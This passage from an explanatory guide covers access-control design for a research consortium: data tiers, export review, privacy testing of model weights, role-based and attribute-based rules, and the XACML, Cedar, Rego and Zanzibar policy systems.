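| Safe settings | Whether the environment is secure enough | Access only from the isolated workspace, with no internet or downloads |
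| Safe data | Whether the owner has removed enough identifying detail | Access only to the files and fields the project needs |
| Safe outputs | Whether results reveal anything about individuals | No export until a reviewer approves it |

Settings are the easiest to enforce automatically. The European requirements in Health-RI's *Vereisten van beveilige verwerkingsomgevingen* include isolating projects' environments from one another and from the open internet, which a system can do without any information about the research. The rule must also cover incoming data. The University of California, Riverside's *Secure Enclave Data Ingress & Decryption Protocol* (2026) requires staff to send restricted data directly from the supplying agency to the enclave, never through a laptop or an ordinary campus server.

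A rule about people or projects only checks a record of someone's earlier judgement. In the UK Biobank case, a researcher who borrowed a registered colleague's credentials would have passed every check on the colleague's training and agreement. The data got out because nobody checked the outputs.

Export review is the procedure for that check. In the consortium, a researcher copies the file to an outgoing folder and explains what it contains and why she needs it outside. A program checks for obvious problems, such as patient codes, one row per person or a table cell that describes fewer than ten people. A reviewer from outside the project then opens the file and compares it with the explanation. If the reviewer approves, the system releases exactly that file and records its hash, so the researcher cannot swap in a different file afterwards.

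Manual review before export works well for a chart or a short table. Model weights are much harder to review because a person cannot read them. A model with one billion parameters at two bytes each fills 2 gigabytes. If a compressed scan takes half a megabyte, a dishonest researcher could hide 4,000 scans in a file of that size. The reviewer can reduce this risk by inspecting the training program and running it in a job the researcher does not control. The system then exports the weights from that run, so the researcher never handles the file.

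### Which way information may flow

Tiers are of little use if a program can read a restricted file and write a copy to an open folder. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed rules to prevent this on US military computers. Let L(s) be the tier of a subject, such as a program, and L(r) the tier of a resource, where tiers rise from open to controlled to restricted. A subject may read a resource only if L(s) ≥ L(r), and may write to it only if L(s) ≤ L(r). People often call these rules "no read up" and "no write down".

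The ban on writing to lower tiers protects against programs as well as people. The doctoral student may be honest and still run a training script from the internet that secretly copies files. The access rules therefore treat her job as the subject, and its tier depends on where she starts it. A job started in a restricted workspace can read the scans and public data but write only to restricted folders. To post a file in the open tier, she starts an open session, which cannot read the scans.

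Bell and LaPadula also required the access matrix to permit each action, so a job working in a tier cannot automatically access everything in it. Their full model adds categories to the levels, so the scans and the company's weights can both be restricted but belong to different categories. A job cleared for only one category cannot read data in the other.

These rules protect only secrecy. Taken literally, they would let an open job write to the hospital scans, because the data would be flowing upwards, so a careless student could overwrite patient images she has no permission to see. Kenneth Biba's model, also from the 1970s, protects integrity by reversing the directions. If I(s) and I(r) are the integrity levels of the subject and resource, the subject may read only if I(s) ≤ I(r) and write only if I(s) ≥ I(r). A program therefore cannot read data less reliable than itself or change files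 more reliable than itself.

If one label served both purposes, the two reading rules would together require L(s) = L(r), so a job on the scans could not read a public dataset. The consortium therefore gives each resource a separate integrity label, with "unchecked" below "checked". The scans are restricted and checked, while a newly downloaded public model is open and unchecked. The student's job is labelled "checked", so it cannot load the public model until a maintainer has confirmed the model's publisher and hash and scanned the file for hidden code.

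#### Harmless data that become sensitive together

Labels are less reliable when people combine datasets. Suppose University B publishes a table of 100,000 patients with their birth year, sex and home area. Eighty birth years, two sexes and 50 areas give 8,000 possible combinations, or about 12 patients for each. A second open table uses the same patient codes and gives the month of admission. Linking the two raises the number of combinations to 96,000, about one per patient, so a neighbour who knows roughly when someone was in hospital might find that person's record.

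The Bell-LaPadula rules let a job that reads two open tables write the linked table to an open folder, even though the linked table reveals more than either source. The Task Force warned in 2022 that data without direct identifiers can still be used to reidentify individuals. To address this, the consortium treats a planned combination as a new resource, which the owners must rate before the project links anything. The project may end up in the restricted tier even if all its sources are open.

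That only helps inside the system, because anyone can link the two tables once both are public. Before publishing a table, University B has to compare it with what is already available, including tables from other organisations, but it cannot foresee what others will publish later.

### A model trained on restricted records

Suppose the doctoral student has finished training her model on the hospital scans and her PI wants to place the weights in the open tier. The PI has a good reason, since other researchers could then check and reuse the work. The NAIRR pilot requires its projects to make their products public "to the extent possible", according to Columbia University.

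The weights start in the restricted tier because the job that produced them read restricted data. A model can memorise some of its training examples, even though its file contains numbers rather than patient records, and the Task Force noted that model-inversion attacks try to extract sensitive training data from a finished model. The consortium therefore treats weights as restricted until a review finds otherwise.

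University B first checks the terms under which it holds the scans. Some terms would rule out release. For example, researchers may not keep even summary results from NIH's controlled genomic repositories outside approved environments, according to UCSF's *Cybersecurity Update for Approved Users of NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data*, and a rule that broad would probably cover weights too. In University B's case, the terms permit release if the model does not reveal information about individual patients. If the student had also trained the model on answers from the company's model, the company would also have to agree to the release.

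A reviewer from the national laboratory then tests whether the model reveals whose scans it was trained on. An attack program tries to distinguish 1,000 scans from the training data from 1,000 similar scans not used to train it. The program is right 52% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. But of the 31 scans it most confidently identifies as training data, 30 are. An attacker who already had a copy of one of those 30 patients' scans could be fairly sure that it was in the hospital's collection, and might learn the patient's diagnosis from that.

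The reviewer refuses the export. The PI could leave the weights where they are and publish only the training code and accuracy figures. She could also ask to let others query the model in the controlled tier, but the same attack might work through queries, so that would need its own review. Instead, she has the student retrain the model with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one patient's scan can affect the result. The new model is slightly less accurate. When the test is repeated, the program's most confident guesses include two training scans and one other, a difference that could easily be chance.

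The reviewer also tries to reconstruct scans from the new weights and fails. These tests cannot rule out a better attack in future, so University B has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. It agrees to the release. The PI works at University A, so a data steward from there cannot give the second approval, and the laboratory's steward gives it instead. The system copies the new weights to the open tier and publishes their hash. The first version stays restricted, as do the training logs and the intermediate copies saved during training, which nobody has tested.

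## Writing role-based rules

The consortium's tiers set the conditions for joining a project, but people involved in the same project still need different permissions. A student submits jobs, a PI chooses the members, and somebody outside the project inspects the exports. Role-based access control defines a role for each of these duties.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, gave the first formal description of the role-based model. The usual approach outside the military let whoever controlled a file decide who else could use it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that in many organisations the data belong to the employer, not to the people who use them. A hospital, for example, may let a doctor prescribe medicine without letting her pass that right to a nurse. University B is similar because PIs elsewhere use its scans but have no right to share them.

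### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

Under the three rules of Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model, a subject can act only if it has an active role, it is authorised for that role, and the role allows the action. These are necessary conditions, so an organisation can add further restrictions. In one of their examples, a trainee has the supervisor role but may use only some of its permissions.

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) described a family of models in terms of sets and relations. According to NIST, a proposal in 2000 merged the two approaches and became a US national standard in 2004, which was revised in 2012. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) was an earlier draft of that standard.

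The model has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. A permission can be written as a pair (a, o), where a is an action and o is a resource. Two relations connect the sets:

- UA ⊆ U × R, the user assignment. The pair (u, r) is in UA if user u has role r.
- PA ⊆ P × R, the permission assignment. The pair (p, r) is in PA if role r includes permission p.

A user can have several roles and a role can have several users, and the same goes for roles and permissions. Users get permissions only through their roles.

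A session begins when a user signs in and activates some of her roles. Let roles(s) be the roles active in session s, all of which must be roles that UA gives her. Session s may perform action a on resource o if and only if

there is a role r in roles(s) such that ((a, o), r) ∈ PA.

Her permissions in the session are therefore those of all her active roles combined, and the system refuses everything else.

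Sessions help with least privilege. Suppose the doctoral student also works on a project that uses only public data. If she activates only her role in that project, a faulty script she runs there cannot access the hospital scans. But in the basic model, Sandhu and colleagues let users decide entirely for themselves which of their roles to activate, so someone in a hurry can activate all her roles.

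### Hierarchies and separation of duty

A role hierarchy saves administrators from entering the same permissions repeatedly. Let r ≥ r′ mean that r is senior to r′ or is the same role. A senior role inherits all the permissions of its juniors, including those they inherited themselves, and two different roles cannot inherit from each other. (In mathematics this is a partial order.) Session s may now perform action a on resource o if and only if

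there are roles r in roles(s) and r′ ≤ r such that ((a, o), r′) ∈ PA.

A user can also activate a junior role by itself, so a PI who only wants to run a job can work as a researcher.

An organisation chart is a poor guide to a role hierarchy, because a manager doesn't always need the access her staff need. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of test engineers who want to keep unfinished work from their project supervisor. They put the engineers' extra permissions in a private role that the supervisor's role does not inherit from. Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, in *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank*, examined a system without inheritance. They found that a hierarchy would shorten the system's tables but might give senior staff more access than their work required, or break the bank's separation of duty.

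Static separation of duty limits the combinations of roles a person can have. In the 2001 draft, each rule is a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. No user may have n or more of the roles in rs, including inherited ones. For example, a company might forbid anyone to have three of the four roles in its purchasing process.

Dynamic separation of duty limits the roles a person can use together. It has the same form, but requires that |roles(s) ∩ rs| < n for every session s. One person could then be both a cashier and a cashier supervisor, but she would have to close her cash drawer before acting as supervisor.

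In 1992 Ferraiolo and Kuhn had used "dynamic" for a different rule, under which a person may initiate some payments and authorise others, but may not authorise a payment she initiated. To enforce this, the system has to check who the user is as well as her role. The formal definition of 2001 doesn't guarantee that this rule holds, because it limits each session separately, so someone could initiate a payment, sign out, and authorise it in a new session.

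### Working out the consortium's roles

The consortium starts by listing the tasks people do in the doctoral student's project, which it calls project 17. They read the scans, run jobs, save results and ask to take files out. Somebody proposes new members and cancels jobs that have gone wrong, somebody else inspects outgoing files, and another person changes quotas and restarts failed jobs. Grouping the permissions for these tasks by who does them gives four roles.

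| Role in project 17 | Its own permissions | Inherits from |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Read the scans; read and write the project folder; submit jobs; request an export | None |
| PI | Query the company's model; propose members; remove members; cancel the project's jobs | Researcher |
| Data steward | Read the outgoing folder; approve or refuse an export | None |
| Administrator | Change quotas; restart failed jobs | None |

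In the access matrix, the PI could grant members permission to read the scans. Under the role-based rules, she only proposes a person for the researcher role, and University B has to agree, as the restricted tier requires. University B's staff can probably judge a request to make someone a researcher on project 17 more easily than a list of four technical permissions.

The administrator role is not senior to any other role, because changing a quota does not require reading scans and inheriting the researcher's permissions would only add risk. Sandhu and colleagues go further, suggesting that roles for managing access could exclude the ordinary roles altogether, so that security administrators control permissions they cannot use themselves.

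Project 17 has a PI, nine researchers, a data steward and an administrator. Listing their permissions person by person takes 48 entries. Using roles takes 25, with 12 to assign people to roles, 12 to give roles their permissions and one for the inheritance between roles. Adding another researcher then takes one entry instead of four.

#### Requesting and approving an export

Nobody should both request and approve an export. For project 17, the consortium writes a static rule, ({researcher-17, steward-17}, 2), so that no one can have both roles. The PI inherits the researcher role, so the rule also stops her from becoming the project's steward.

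The rule applies within one project. If it applied across the whole consortium, no active researcher could be a steward, and few of the remaining people would understand medical images. Sandhu and colleagues similarly suggest that someone might be a programmer on one project and a tester on another, but not both on the same one. However, two friendly PIs could act as stewards for each other and approve whatever they liked, so the consortium chooses each steward from a different partner than the PI's.

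Controlled projects need a different rule because their PI both approves exports and inherits the right to request them, so she could approve her own requests. A static rule cannot prevent this, since the 2001 draft does not allow a separation set to include two roles when one inherits from the other. The consortium could move the right to request exports into a private role, but then the PI could never export anything herself. It instead uses the 1992 kind of rule, in which the system records who requested each export and refuses an approval from the same person. The PI's own requests go to the data steward.

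Both rules fail if one person has two accounts. Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation of duty fails unless each user identifier belongs to exactly one person. This is a risk in a consortium, where a researcher with a joint post might have one login from University A and another from the national laboratory. She could request an export with the first and approve it with the second.

### Role explosion

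A single researcher role would give access to all 300 project folders, so each project needs its own version of each role. The number of roles grows further if they must also reflect whether a person's training is current and whether a data agreement covers their employer.

| What the role distinguishes | Calculation | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 4 | 4 |
| Job and project | 4 × 300 | 1,200 |
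| Job, project and training | 4 × 300 × 2 | up to 2,400 |
| Job, project, training and data agreement | 4 × 300 × 2 × 2 | up to 4,800 |

This is role explosion. In *Adding Attributes to Role Based Access Control*, Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) describe it as a need for thousands of separate roles to cover different collections of permissions. They note that n yes-or-no facts can require up to 2ⁿ roles, one for each combination. A third such fact would take the consortium to 9,600 roles.

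The real number would be lower, because some combinations never occur and others grant no access. A restricted project needs no role for researchers whose training has lapsed. But the remaining roles still need constant attention. When a researcher's training expires, someone has to move her to a different role that day in every project where training matters, and move her back after she takes the course.

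#### The bank with 1,300 roles

NIST's *Role Engineering and RBAC Standards* reports that a European bank with over 50,000 employees needed about 1,300 roles. The consortium has almost as many, 1,200, for only 2,000 users.

Schaad and colleagues describe how the bank, Dresdner Bank, arrived at that number. It defines a role as a combination of an official position, such as clerk or group manager, and a job function, such as financial analyst. Its 65 positions and 368 functions allowed 23,920 possible roles, but only about 1,300 were in use. About 40,000 of its employees used the system, or about 31 per role, whereas the consortium has fewer than two users per role.

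Much of the difference arises because the bank leaves the branch out of its roles. A financial adviser may see only the accounts at her own branch, but the bank has no separate adviser role for each branch. When she opens the program, the access system sends it her branch and permissions, and the program uses the branch to limit what she sees. With 1,459 branches worldwide, building the branch into every role could have produced almost 1.9 million roles. A project in the consortium is like a branch in the bank, so the fair comparison is between the bank's 1,300 roles and the consortium's four.

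The bank's system also had problems that a consortium is likely to share. It had no sessions, so an employee who took on a second role to cover for a sick colleague had the permissions of both at once. The personnel database updated most people's roles every night, which removed leavers automatically. But it did not include the hundreds of consultants and temporary staff, who changed constantly. The access team gave them permissions directly, bypassing the usual division of work between departments. The consortium's visiting students and short-term researchers could easily become a similar exception.

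### Keeping roles manageable

#### Templates

With a template, staff define a role once and the system creates a copy for each new project, filling in the project's folder, allowance and members. The consortium needs at most four templates for each of its three tiers, so staff maintain no more than 12 definitions instead of 1,200. Closing a project removes its four roles together.

Templates work best when projects are alike. The 240 open projects would each get a data steward role for approving exports, even though exports from the open tier don't need approval. Leaving that role out would reduce the total number of roles to 960. If 30 other projects each asked for one special role, staff would have 30 definitions to maintain by hand, more than all the templates together. A template can also create the extra roles for training and data agreements, but it can't move people between them when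 their training or agreements change. It would be simpler to check training and agreements separately from the role, as the bank does with branches.

#### Role engineering

Role engineering means working out what roles an organisation needs. The top-down approach starts from the work people do, as the consortium's did for project 17. NIST lists several methods, including one by Neumann and Strembeck that adapts the way software engineers identify what a new system must do. The US Department of Veterans Affairs based the process for its hospitals on this method.

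Basing roles on tasks supports least privilege because every permission has a task to justify it. If nobody can name the task that requires a permission, the role should not include it. But writing the roles is slow, because it needs both people who understand the research and people who understand the system. The roles can also go out of date quickly. Kuhn and colleagues write that critics often fault role-based systems for a difficult initial set-up and for inflexibility in rapidly changing fields, and AI research is one such field.

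#### Role mining

Role mining works from the bottom up, using a record of the permissions people already have. Let UPA be the set of pairs (u, p) in which user u has permission p. The basic problem is to find a set of roles R and relations UA and PA that make |R| as small as possible, on the condition that

(u, p) ∈ UPA if and only if some role r in R has (u, r) ∈ UA and (p, r) ∈ PA.

Roles must give each user exactly the permissions they started with. In *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration*, Tripunitara (2024) illustrates the problem with five users and five permissions, here lettered a to e. The minimum is four roles, such as W = {a, b}, X = {a, c}, Y = {d} and Z = {e}.

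| User | Existing permissions | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | W, X |
| 2 | a, c, d | X, Y |
| 3 | a, b, c, e | W, X, Z |
| 4 | a, b, e | W, Z |
| 5 | d, e | Y, Z |

Finding the minimum is easy at this size but NP-hard in general. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always find it in time bounded by a fixed power of the record's size. Tripunitara explains that, under the same assumption, no such algorithm can even guarantee a result within a factor of n^δ of the minimum, for any δ between 0 and 1, where n is the size of the input.

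Real records are often easier than the worst case. Tripunitara's program looked for the largest possible blocks in which every user has every permission, since a smallest set of roles can be built entirely from these blocks. It found the exact minimum number of roles for more than half of a recent set of test records. For the rest, he used shortcuts that usually give few roles but don't guarantee the minimum. Another approach accepts some mismatch with the original record in return for fewer roles, and *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) examines this trade-off. But a mismatch means that someone loses or gains a permission, and a gain may violate least privilege.

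The larger problem is that the existing permissions may be wrong. *PRISM* (2026) points out that role mining fits the historical record without checking whether people need the permissions in it. Suppose all 2,000 users can currently open all 300 project folders. The smallest solution is then a single role that opens everything, which is mathematically optimal but does not improve security. A new consortium also has no record to mine. Mining is more useful for checking an older system, where a role that matches no recognisable job may point to permissions that somebody forgot to remove.

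### Who can reach a resource

Roles make it especially easy to find out who can use something. To list everyone who can read the hospital scans, an administrator finds the roles that include the permission, adds any roles senior to them, and looks up the people in them. At most 15 projects use the scans, so she checks no more than 15 researcher roles, the 15 PI roles above them, and the roles of University B's own maintainers. University B can then question any names it doesn't expect.

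Ordinary user groups often make it harder to see a group's permissions than its members. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of Unix, whose descendants run most research clusters. Listing the members of a Unix group is easy, but finding out what the group can open generally means searching the entire file system. They argue that a true role should make both about equally easy to see.

Some role-based products do not meet that standard. The 2001 draft requires a system to be able to list the users in a role and the roles of a user, but listing the permissions of a role is optional because many widely accepted products could not do it. The consortium should therefore ask for this function before choosing its software. Even then, the list covers only access that people have through roles, so it leaves out anyone with root access and anyone a file's owner has added to a separate access control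 list.

#### The RTI study

The best-known evidence on costs and savings is from *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010), which the research institute RTI International prepared for NIST. Between July and September 2010, RTI surveyed managers responsible for computer access and used data from more than 150 organisations. It compared how long tasks took with and without roles, converted the difference into wages, and extrapolated the results to US organisations with more than 500 employees in the industries it covered.

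O'Connor and Loomis estimated that roles saved $11 billion between 1994 and 2009 and cost $5 billion to adopt, for a net benefit of $6 billion. About four-fifths of the savings came from maintaining access rules, including regular reviews of who could do what. Setting up accounts contributed much less. Removing a departing employee's permissions took 4.7 minutes with roles and 7.6 minutes with access control lists. Of the organisations that used roles, 84% said roles had made maintaining their access rules more efficient.

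Adopting role-based access control took about 18 months on average and cost $241 per employee, mostly for staff time. The largest expense was designing roles and assigning people and permissions to them. One organisation had created so many roles that maintaining them became an unexpected burden. Others said they could never fit some of their users and permissions into fixed roles at a reasonable cost.

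The totals are rough because they depend on managers' own estimates, and organisations interested in roles may have been more likely to answer. NIST also had a stake in the result, since the study credited NIST's work with $1.1 billion of the benefit. Educational services made up only 6% of the sample, and the study did not put a value on better security.

At the study's average figures, the consortium would pay about $480,000 in 2009 dollars to introduce roles for its 2,000 users and save about $286,000 a year, recovering the cost in roughly 20 months. It would probably save less if it maintained 1,200 roles by hand, because most of the savings come from managing many people through a few stable jobs. The estimate is more plausible with templates, although the consortium would still have to keep up with students who join for a single term.

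## Writing attribute-based rules

Attribute-based access control avoids role explosion by looking up facts about a researcher when she requests access. If her training lapses, the system takes that into account at her next request, and nobody has to move her to another role.

### The model

According to NIST (2014), vendors spent about a decade adding attribute-based features without agreeing on what "attribute-based access control" meant. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) gave US agencies a common definition. Each attribute has a name and a value, such as employer = University A. Some attributes describe the subject and others the resource. Environment conditions, such as the date or threat level, are independent of both. A policy is a set of rules that state which combinations of values allow which actions.

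Let A(x) stand for the attributes of x. When subject s asks to perform action a on resource r in environment e,

decision = P(A(s), A(r), a, A(e)),

where P is the policy and the decision is permit or deny. In the 2014 definition, the action is just a value, such as "read". The draft standard OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) gives actions attributes too, so a rule could treat a download of ten files differently from one of ten thousand.

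Hu and colleagues describe the older models as in some ways special cases of attribute-based access control. An access control list uses the subject's identity as an attribute, and a role-based system uses the subject's role. A rule that uses more attributes can be narrower. In their example, one rule lets all employees read a file, a narrower one lets only employees on project A read it, and the narrowest lets those employees read it only during office hours.

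### Following one request

Suppose the doctoral student's training job tries to open the hospital scans.

1. The policy enforcement point, here part of the storage system, stops the request before the file opens. It passes on the student's identity, the name of the dataset and the action.
2. A context handler puts the request into a standard form and collects the attributes that the rules need.
3. It gets them from policy information points. The personnel database at University A supplies her employer, the training office supplies the date of her last course, and the consortium's own records supply her projects and the dataset's tier.
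4. The policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns an answer.
5. The enforcement point opens the file or returns an error.

Staff write, test and store the rules beforehand at a policy administration point.

One decision point can serve the storage, the scheduler and the web portal at both sites, so staff need to change a rule only once. But if that decision point fails, every enforcement point has to either refuse everyone or let people in unchecked. Hu and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which each organisation runs its own decision point and draws its rules from a common store.

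A permit can come with an obligation, an action the enforcement point must take besides opening the file. University B, for example, requires a log entry for every read. Under ACAL, an enforcement point that cannot carry out an obligation must deny access. The log entry should identify the student, even though the rule does not name her, because otherwise nobody could later tell who read the scans.

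### The consortium's dataset rule

Hu and colleagues recommend writing each rule in plain language before turning it into code. Many organisations find the change to attributes difficult because they have never written their rules down. The owner of some data may simply have asked herself whether she knew the person. The consortium starts with this sentence:

*A researcher may read a dataset if its owner has approved her project for it, she completed her data training less than 365 days ago, her session runs in a tier at least as protected as the dataset's, and the data agreement covers her employer.*

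The rule applies to every dataset with a data agreement. Most of these are in the restricted tier, which already requires yearly training, and the consortium extends that requirement to the few in the controlled tier.

Two phrases in the sentence are ambiguous. "Her project" is unclear because some users belong to several projects. If any of them counted, a researcher could read the scans while working on a project that has nothing to do with them. The consortium therefore makes each session name one project. "Her employer" is unclear for people with joint posts. University B insists that the agreement cover all of a researcher's employers, since somebody who also works for the company might use the scans there. (A student's university counts as her employer.)

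For a researcher u, a session s, a dataset d and today's date t, the rule permits reading if and only if all four conditions hold:

1. project(s) ∈ projects(u) ∩ approved(d)
2. 0 ≤ t − trained(u) < 365
3. L(s) ≥ L(d)
4. employers(u) ≠ ∅ and employers(u) ⊆ covered(d)

The first condition means that the session's project is one of hers and the owner has approved it for the dataset. In the third condition, L gives the tier, as in the Bell-LaPadula rules.

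Two parts of the formula guard against bad records. The "0 ≤" rejects course dates in the future. If a clerk typed 2062 instead of 2026 as the year of a course, the training would be a negative number of days old, which is less than 365. The fourth condition requires at least one employer because the empty set is a subset of every set, so a person with no employment record would otherwise pass.

On 1 December 2026 the decision point receives three requests to read the hospital scans, all from sessions that name project 17. The data agreement covers the two universities and the national laboratory.

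| | Doctoral student, restricted workspace | Doctoral student, open notebook | Laboratory researcher, restricted workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project approved | yes | yes | yes |
| Last training | 14 January 2026, 321 days ago: yes | 321 days ago: yes | 20 November 2025, 376 days ago: no |
| Session's tier high enough | yes | no | yes |
| Employers covered | University A: yes | University A: yes | National laboratory: yes |
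| Decision | permit | refuse | refuse |

The student gets different answers depending on where she is working, although nothing about her has changed. If she takes no further course, she will lose access on 14 January 2027, when her training is 365 days old, possibly in the middle of an experiment. The consortium sends a reminder 30 days before access ends, and refusal messages include the condition the researcher failed and whom to contact.

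### When rules conflict or facts are missing

The dataset rule only grants access, so the consortium needs a second rule to take it away, for example when someone reports a stolen login. This rule denies every request from an account on a suspension register, which security staff at all four partners can update. A thief using the student's login from a restricted workspace would satisfy the first rule, but the second would deny the request once the account was on the register.

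In ACAL, a rule whose condition is true returns the effect its author gave it, permit or deny. If the condition is false, the result is NotApplicable. If an error prevents evaluation, the result is Indeterminate. A combining algorithm then turns the results of all the rules into one answer:

- Under deny-overrides, a single deny decides the matter.
- Under permit-overrides, a single permit does.
- Under first-applicable, the first rule in the list that applies decides, so the order in which staff wrote the rules matters.

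In XACML 3.0, the standard from which ACAL developed, a rule's author can treat a missing attribute as an error or as an empty list. The choice is especially important if the register fails to respond. The table shows the result for a request that satisfies the dataset rule.

| Suspension register | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Account not listed | permit | permit |
| Account listed | deny | permit |
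| No response, treated as an error | Indeterminate | permit |
| No response, treated as an empty list | permit | permit |

Only deny-overrides stops the thief. When the register fails, it does so only if the rule treats the missing answer as an error, so that the decision point returns Indeterminate, and the enforcement point refuses anything other than a clear permit. ACAL calls such an enforcement point "deny-biased". It also denies by default, because the decision point returns NotApplicable for a request that no rule covers. During a register failure, nobody can read the scans until the register is working again.

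Missing training dates raise a similar problem. A researcher may have taken several courses, so the dataset rule must use the latest date. ACAL's function for finding it returns Indeterminate if there are no dates, unless the rule's author supplies a default. A default of 1 January 1900 would refuse everyone without a training record, while a default of today's date would grant them all access.

Deny-overrides can produce unfair results. In one of ACAL's examples, one rule lets patients read their own medical records and another bars administrators from the medical parts of any record. An administrator who is also a patient falls under both, so deny-overrides stops her from reading the medical parts of her own record. Permit-overrides would let her read them, but it would also weaken every other prohibition in the policy. It would be better to rewrite the second rule so that it excludes an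 administrator's own record.

Jointly owned data need more than deny-overrides. Hu and colleagues advise that shared resources follow the most restrictive policy, depending on the agreement between the owners. Suppose a project builds a dataset from University B's scans and answers from the company's model. If University B's policy permits a request and the company's has no rule about it, deny-overrides returns permit, although the company never agreed. The consortium therefore makes each owner's policy return deny unless one of its rules permits the request, then combines the two results with deny-overrides, so both owners have to agree. XACML 3.0 calls the method used within each policy deny-unless-permit. The name is misleading, because one permit within a policy still overrides any number of denials.

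### Three policy languages

A policy language puts such rules in a form that a decision point can evaluate. XACML, Cedar and Rego can all express the dataset rule, but they handle conflicts and missing facts differently.

#### XACML

XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, has the widest range of built-in concepts for access control. Its rules can compare dates, do arithmetic, test sets, read values inside a document and impose obligations. They can also distinguish several subjects in one request, such as a person and the program she is using. Policy authors can choose the algorithm that combines the results of different rules or define their own.

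XACML is also wordy. ACAL's simplest example, which lets anyone with an email address at a certain domain do anything, takes more than 30 lines. In February 2026 OASIS, the standards body responsible for XACML, published drafts that separate the concepts from the notation. ACAL defines the concepts, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) expresses them in XML, and OASIS's *JSON Representation of ACAL Version 1.0 (JACAL)* (2026) expresses them in JSON, a more compact format. OASIS's *Minutes for 18 September 2025 TC Meeting* (2025) list only three voting members in the group doing this work, two of whom edited the drafts. A consortium that adopts the new version should probably ask its suppliers how long they intend to support it.

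#### Cedar

Cedar has fewer features, which makes its policies easier to read and check. It can express roles, attributes and relationships, according to CNCF's *Cedar*. Each policy either permits or forbids access, and a forbid always overrides a permit. Its developers proved this property of the language with a theorem prover, and they test the working code against the formal specification. The limited design also allows automated tools to analyze policies, for example to confirm that a rewritten policy grants the same access as the old one.

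Cedar skips any policy that produces an error, including one that forbids access. If the suspension rule referred to a missing attribute, Cedar would ignore the rule and might let the thief in. A validator can warn authors about optional attributes before they put a policy into use, so the consortium should require that check.

In October 2025, Cedar joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects. It entered at the Sandbox level, for early-stage projects (AWS, *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project*).

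#### Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose decision engine. Rules in Rego are conditions over structured documents, and programs query the engine. The engine can run inside another program or as a separate service on the same machine, according to DevClass' *OPA gets to leave the sandbox to play with the big kids*. Because Rego is not specific to access control, a query can return more than permit or deny, such as a list of the files a user may see.

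This flexibility means the author also has to specify the default answer and how to resolve conflicts. In Rego, a condition that refers to missing data is undefined, and "not" applied to something undefined is true. A rule that permits access if the account is "not suspended" would therefore grant access if the suspension data failed to load. To prevent this, the author has to add a condition that the data are present.

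Open Policy Agent is the more established of the two CNCF projects. It reached graduation, the foundation's highest level, in February 2021, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021). Its creators moved to Apple in August 2025, along with many colleagues from Styra, the company that had led its development. The creators told users in a note that the licence and governance would stay the same and that monthly releases would continue. Apple already used the engine for its cloud services.

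| | Who settles conflicts | Effect of missing data on a rule that denies |
|---|---|---|
| XACML | The author chooses an algorithm | An error or an empty list, as the author chooses |
| Cedar | The language: forbid always wins | Cedar skips the rule if it produces an error |
| Rego | The author writes the logic | The rule has no effect unless the author checks for the data |

Cedar's fixed way of resolving conflicts is useful to the consortium because four partners will be writing rules, and none can accidentally override another's prohibition. XACML would be a better fit if the policy itself had to include obligations such as University B's log entry.

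### Relationship-based rules

Relationship-based access control stores connections between things, such as a student's membership in project 17 and that project's approval to use a set of scans. It decides a request by looking for a chain of these connections from the subject to the resource. It is closely related to the attribute-based model, since "member of project 17" could equally be an attribute of the student.

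The best-known example is Zanzibar, which Pang, Cáceres and colleagues described in *Zanzibar* (2019). Google uses it for Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other services. Each stored relationship has the form object#relation@user. The consortium could write:

- project:17#member@student
- dataset:scans#reader@project:17#member

The second line makes every member of project 17 a reader of the scans. To check whether the student is a reader, the system uses the second line to find the project and the first line to confirm that she is a member. Further rules can derive one relationship from another. For example, they can make every editor of a document a viewer as well, or let a document inherit the viewers of its folder. Rules can also combine groups by union, intersection and exclusion.

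Relationships suit the first condition of the dataset rule but not the second. Zanzibar's published model cannot compare a training date with today's date, so a separate program would have to delete the student's relationship on the day her training expired. The session's tier is also hard to express as a relationship, because it changes whenever she opens a different workspace. A language such as Cedar can use relationships for the first condition and attributes for the others.

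#### Speed and out-of-date permissions

In 2019 Zanzibar stored more than two trillion permissions and handled millions of checks per second, answering over 95% of them within 10 milliseconds. Over three years it was available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Google used thousands of servers to achieve this, so a small consortium should not expect the same performance.

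Even a 10-millisecond access decision can be too slow for a training job that needs one for every file. If the job read 100,000 scan files and waited for each decision, the checks would add 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A single check when the job opens the collection would avoid the delay, but it would miss a suspension that began while the job was running.

Zanzibar gets much of its speed from local copies of the permissions, which can be out of date. Pang and colleagues call one result the "new enemy" problem. Suppose University B removes a researcher from the scan collection and then adds new scans. If the laboratory's site still has the old permissions, the researcher can open the new scans. Zanzibar prevents this by giving each new version of the content a token that records the time. Later checks must use permissions at least as recent as the token. Most checks can still use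 a local copy, but those involving new content wait for newer permissions if necessary.

### The quality of attributes

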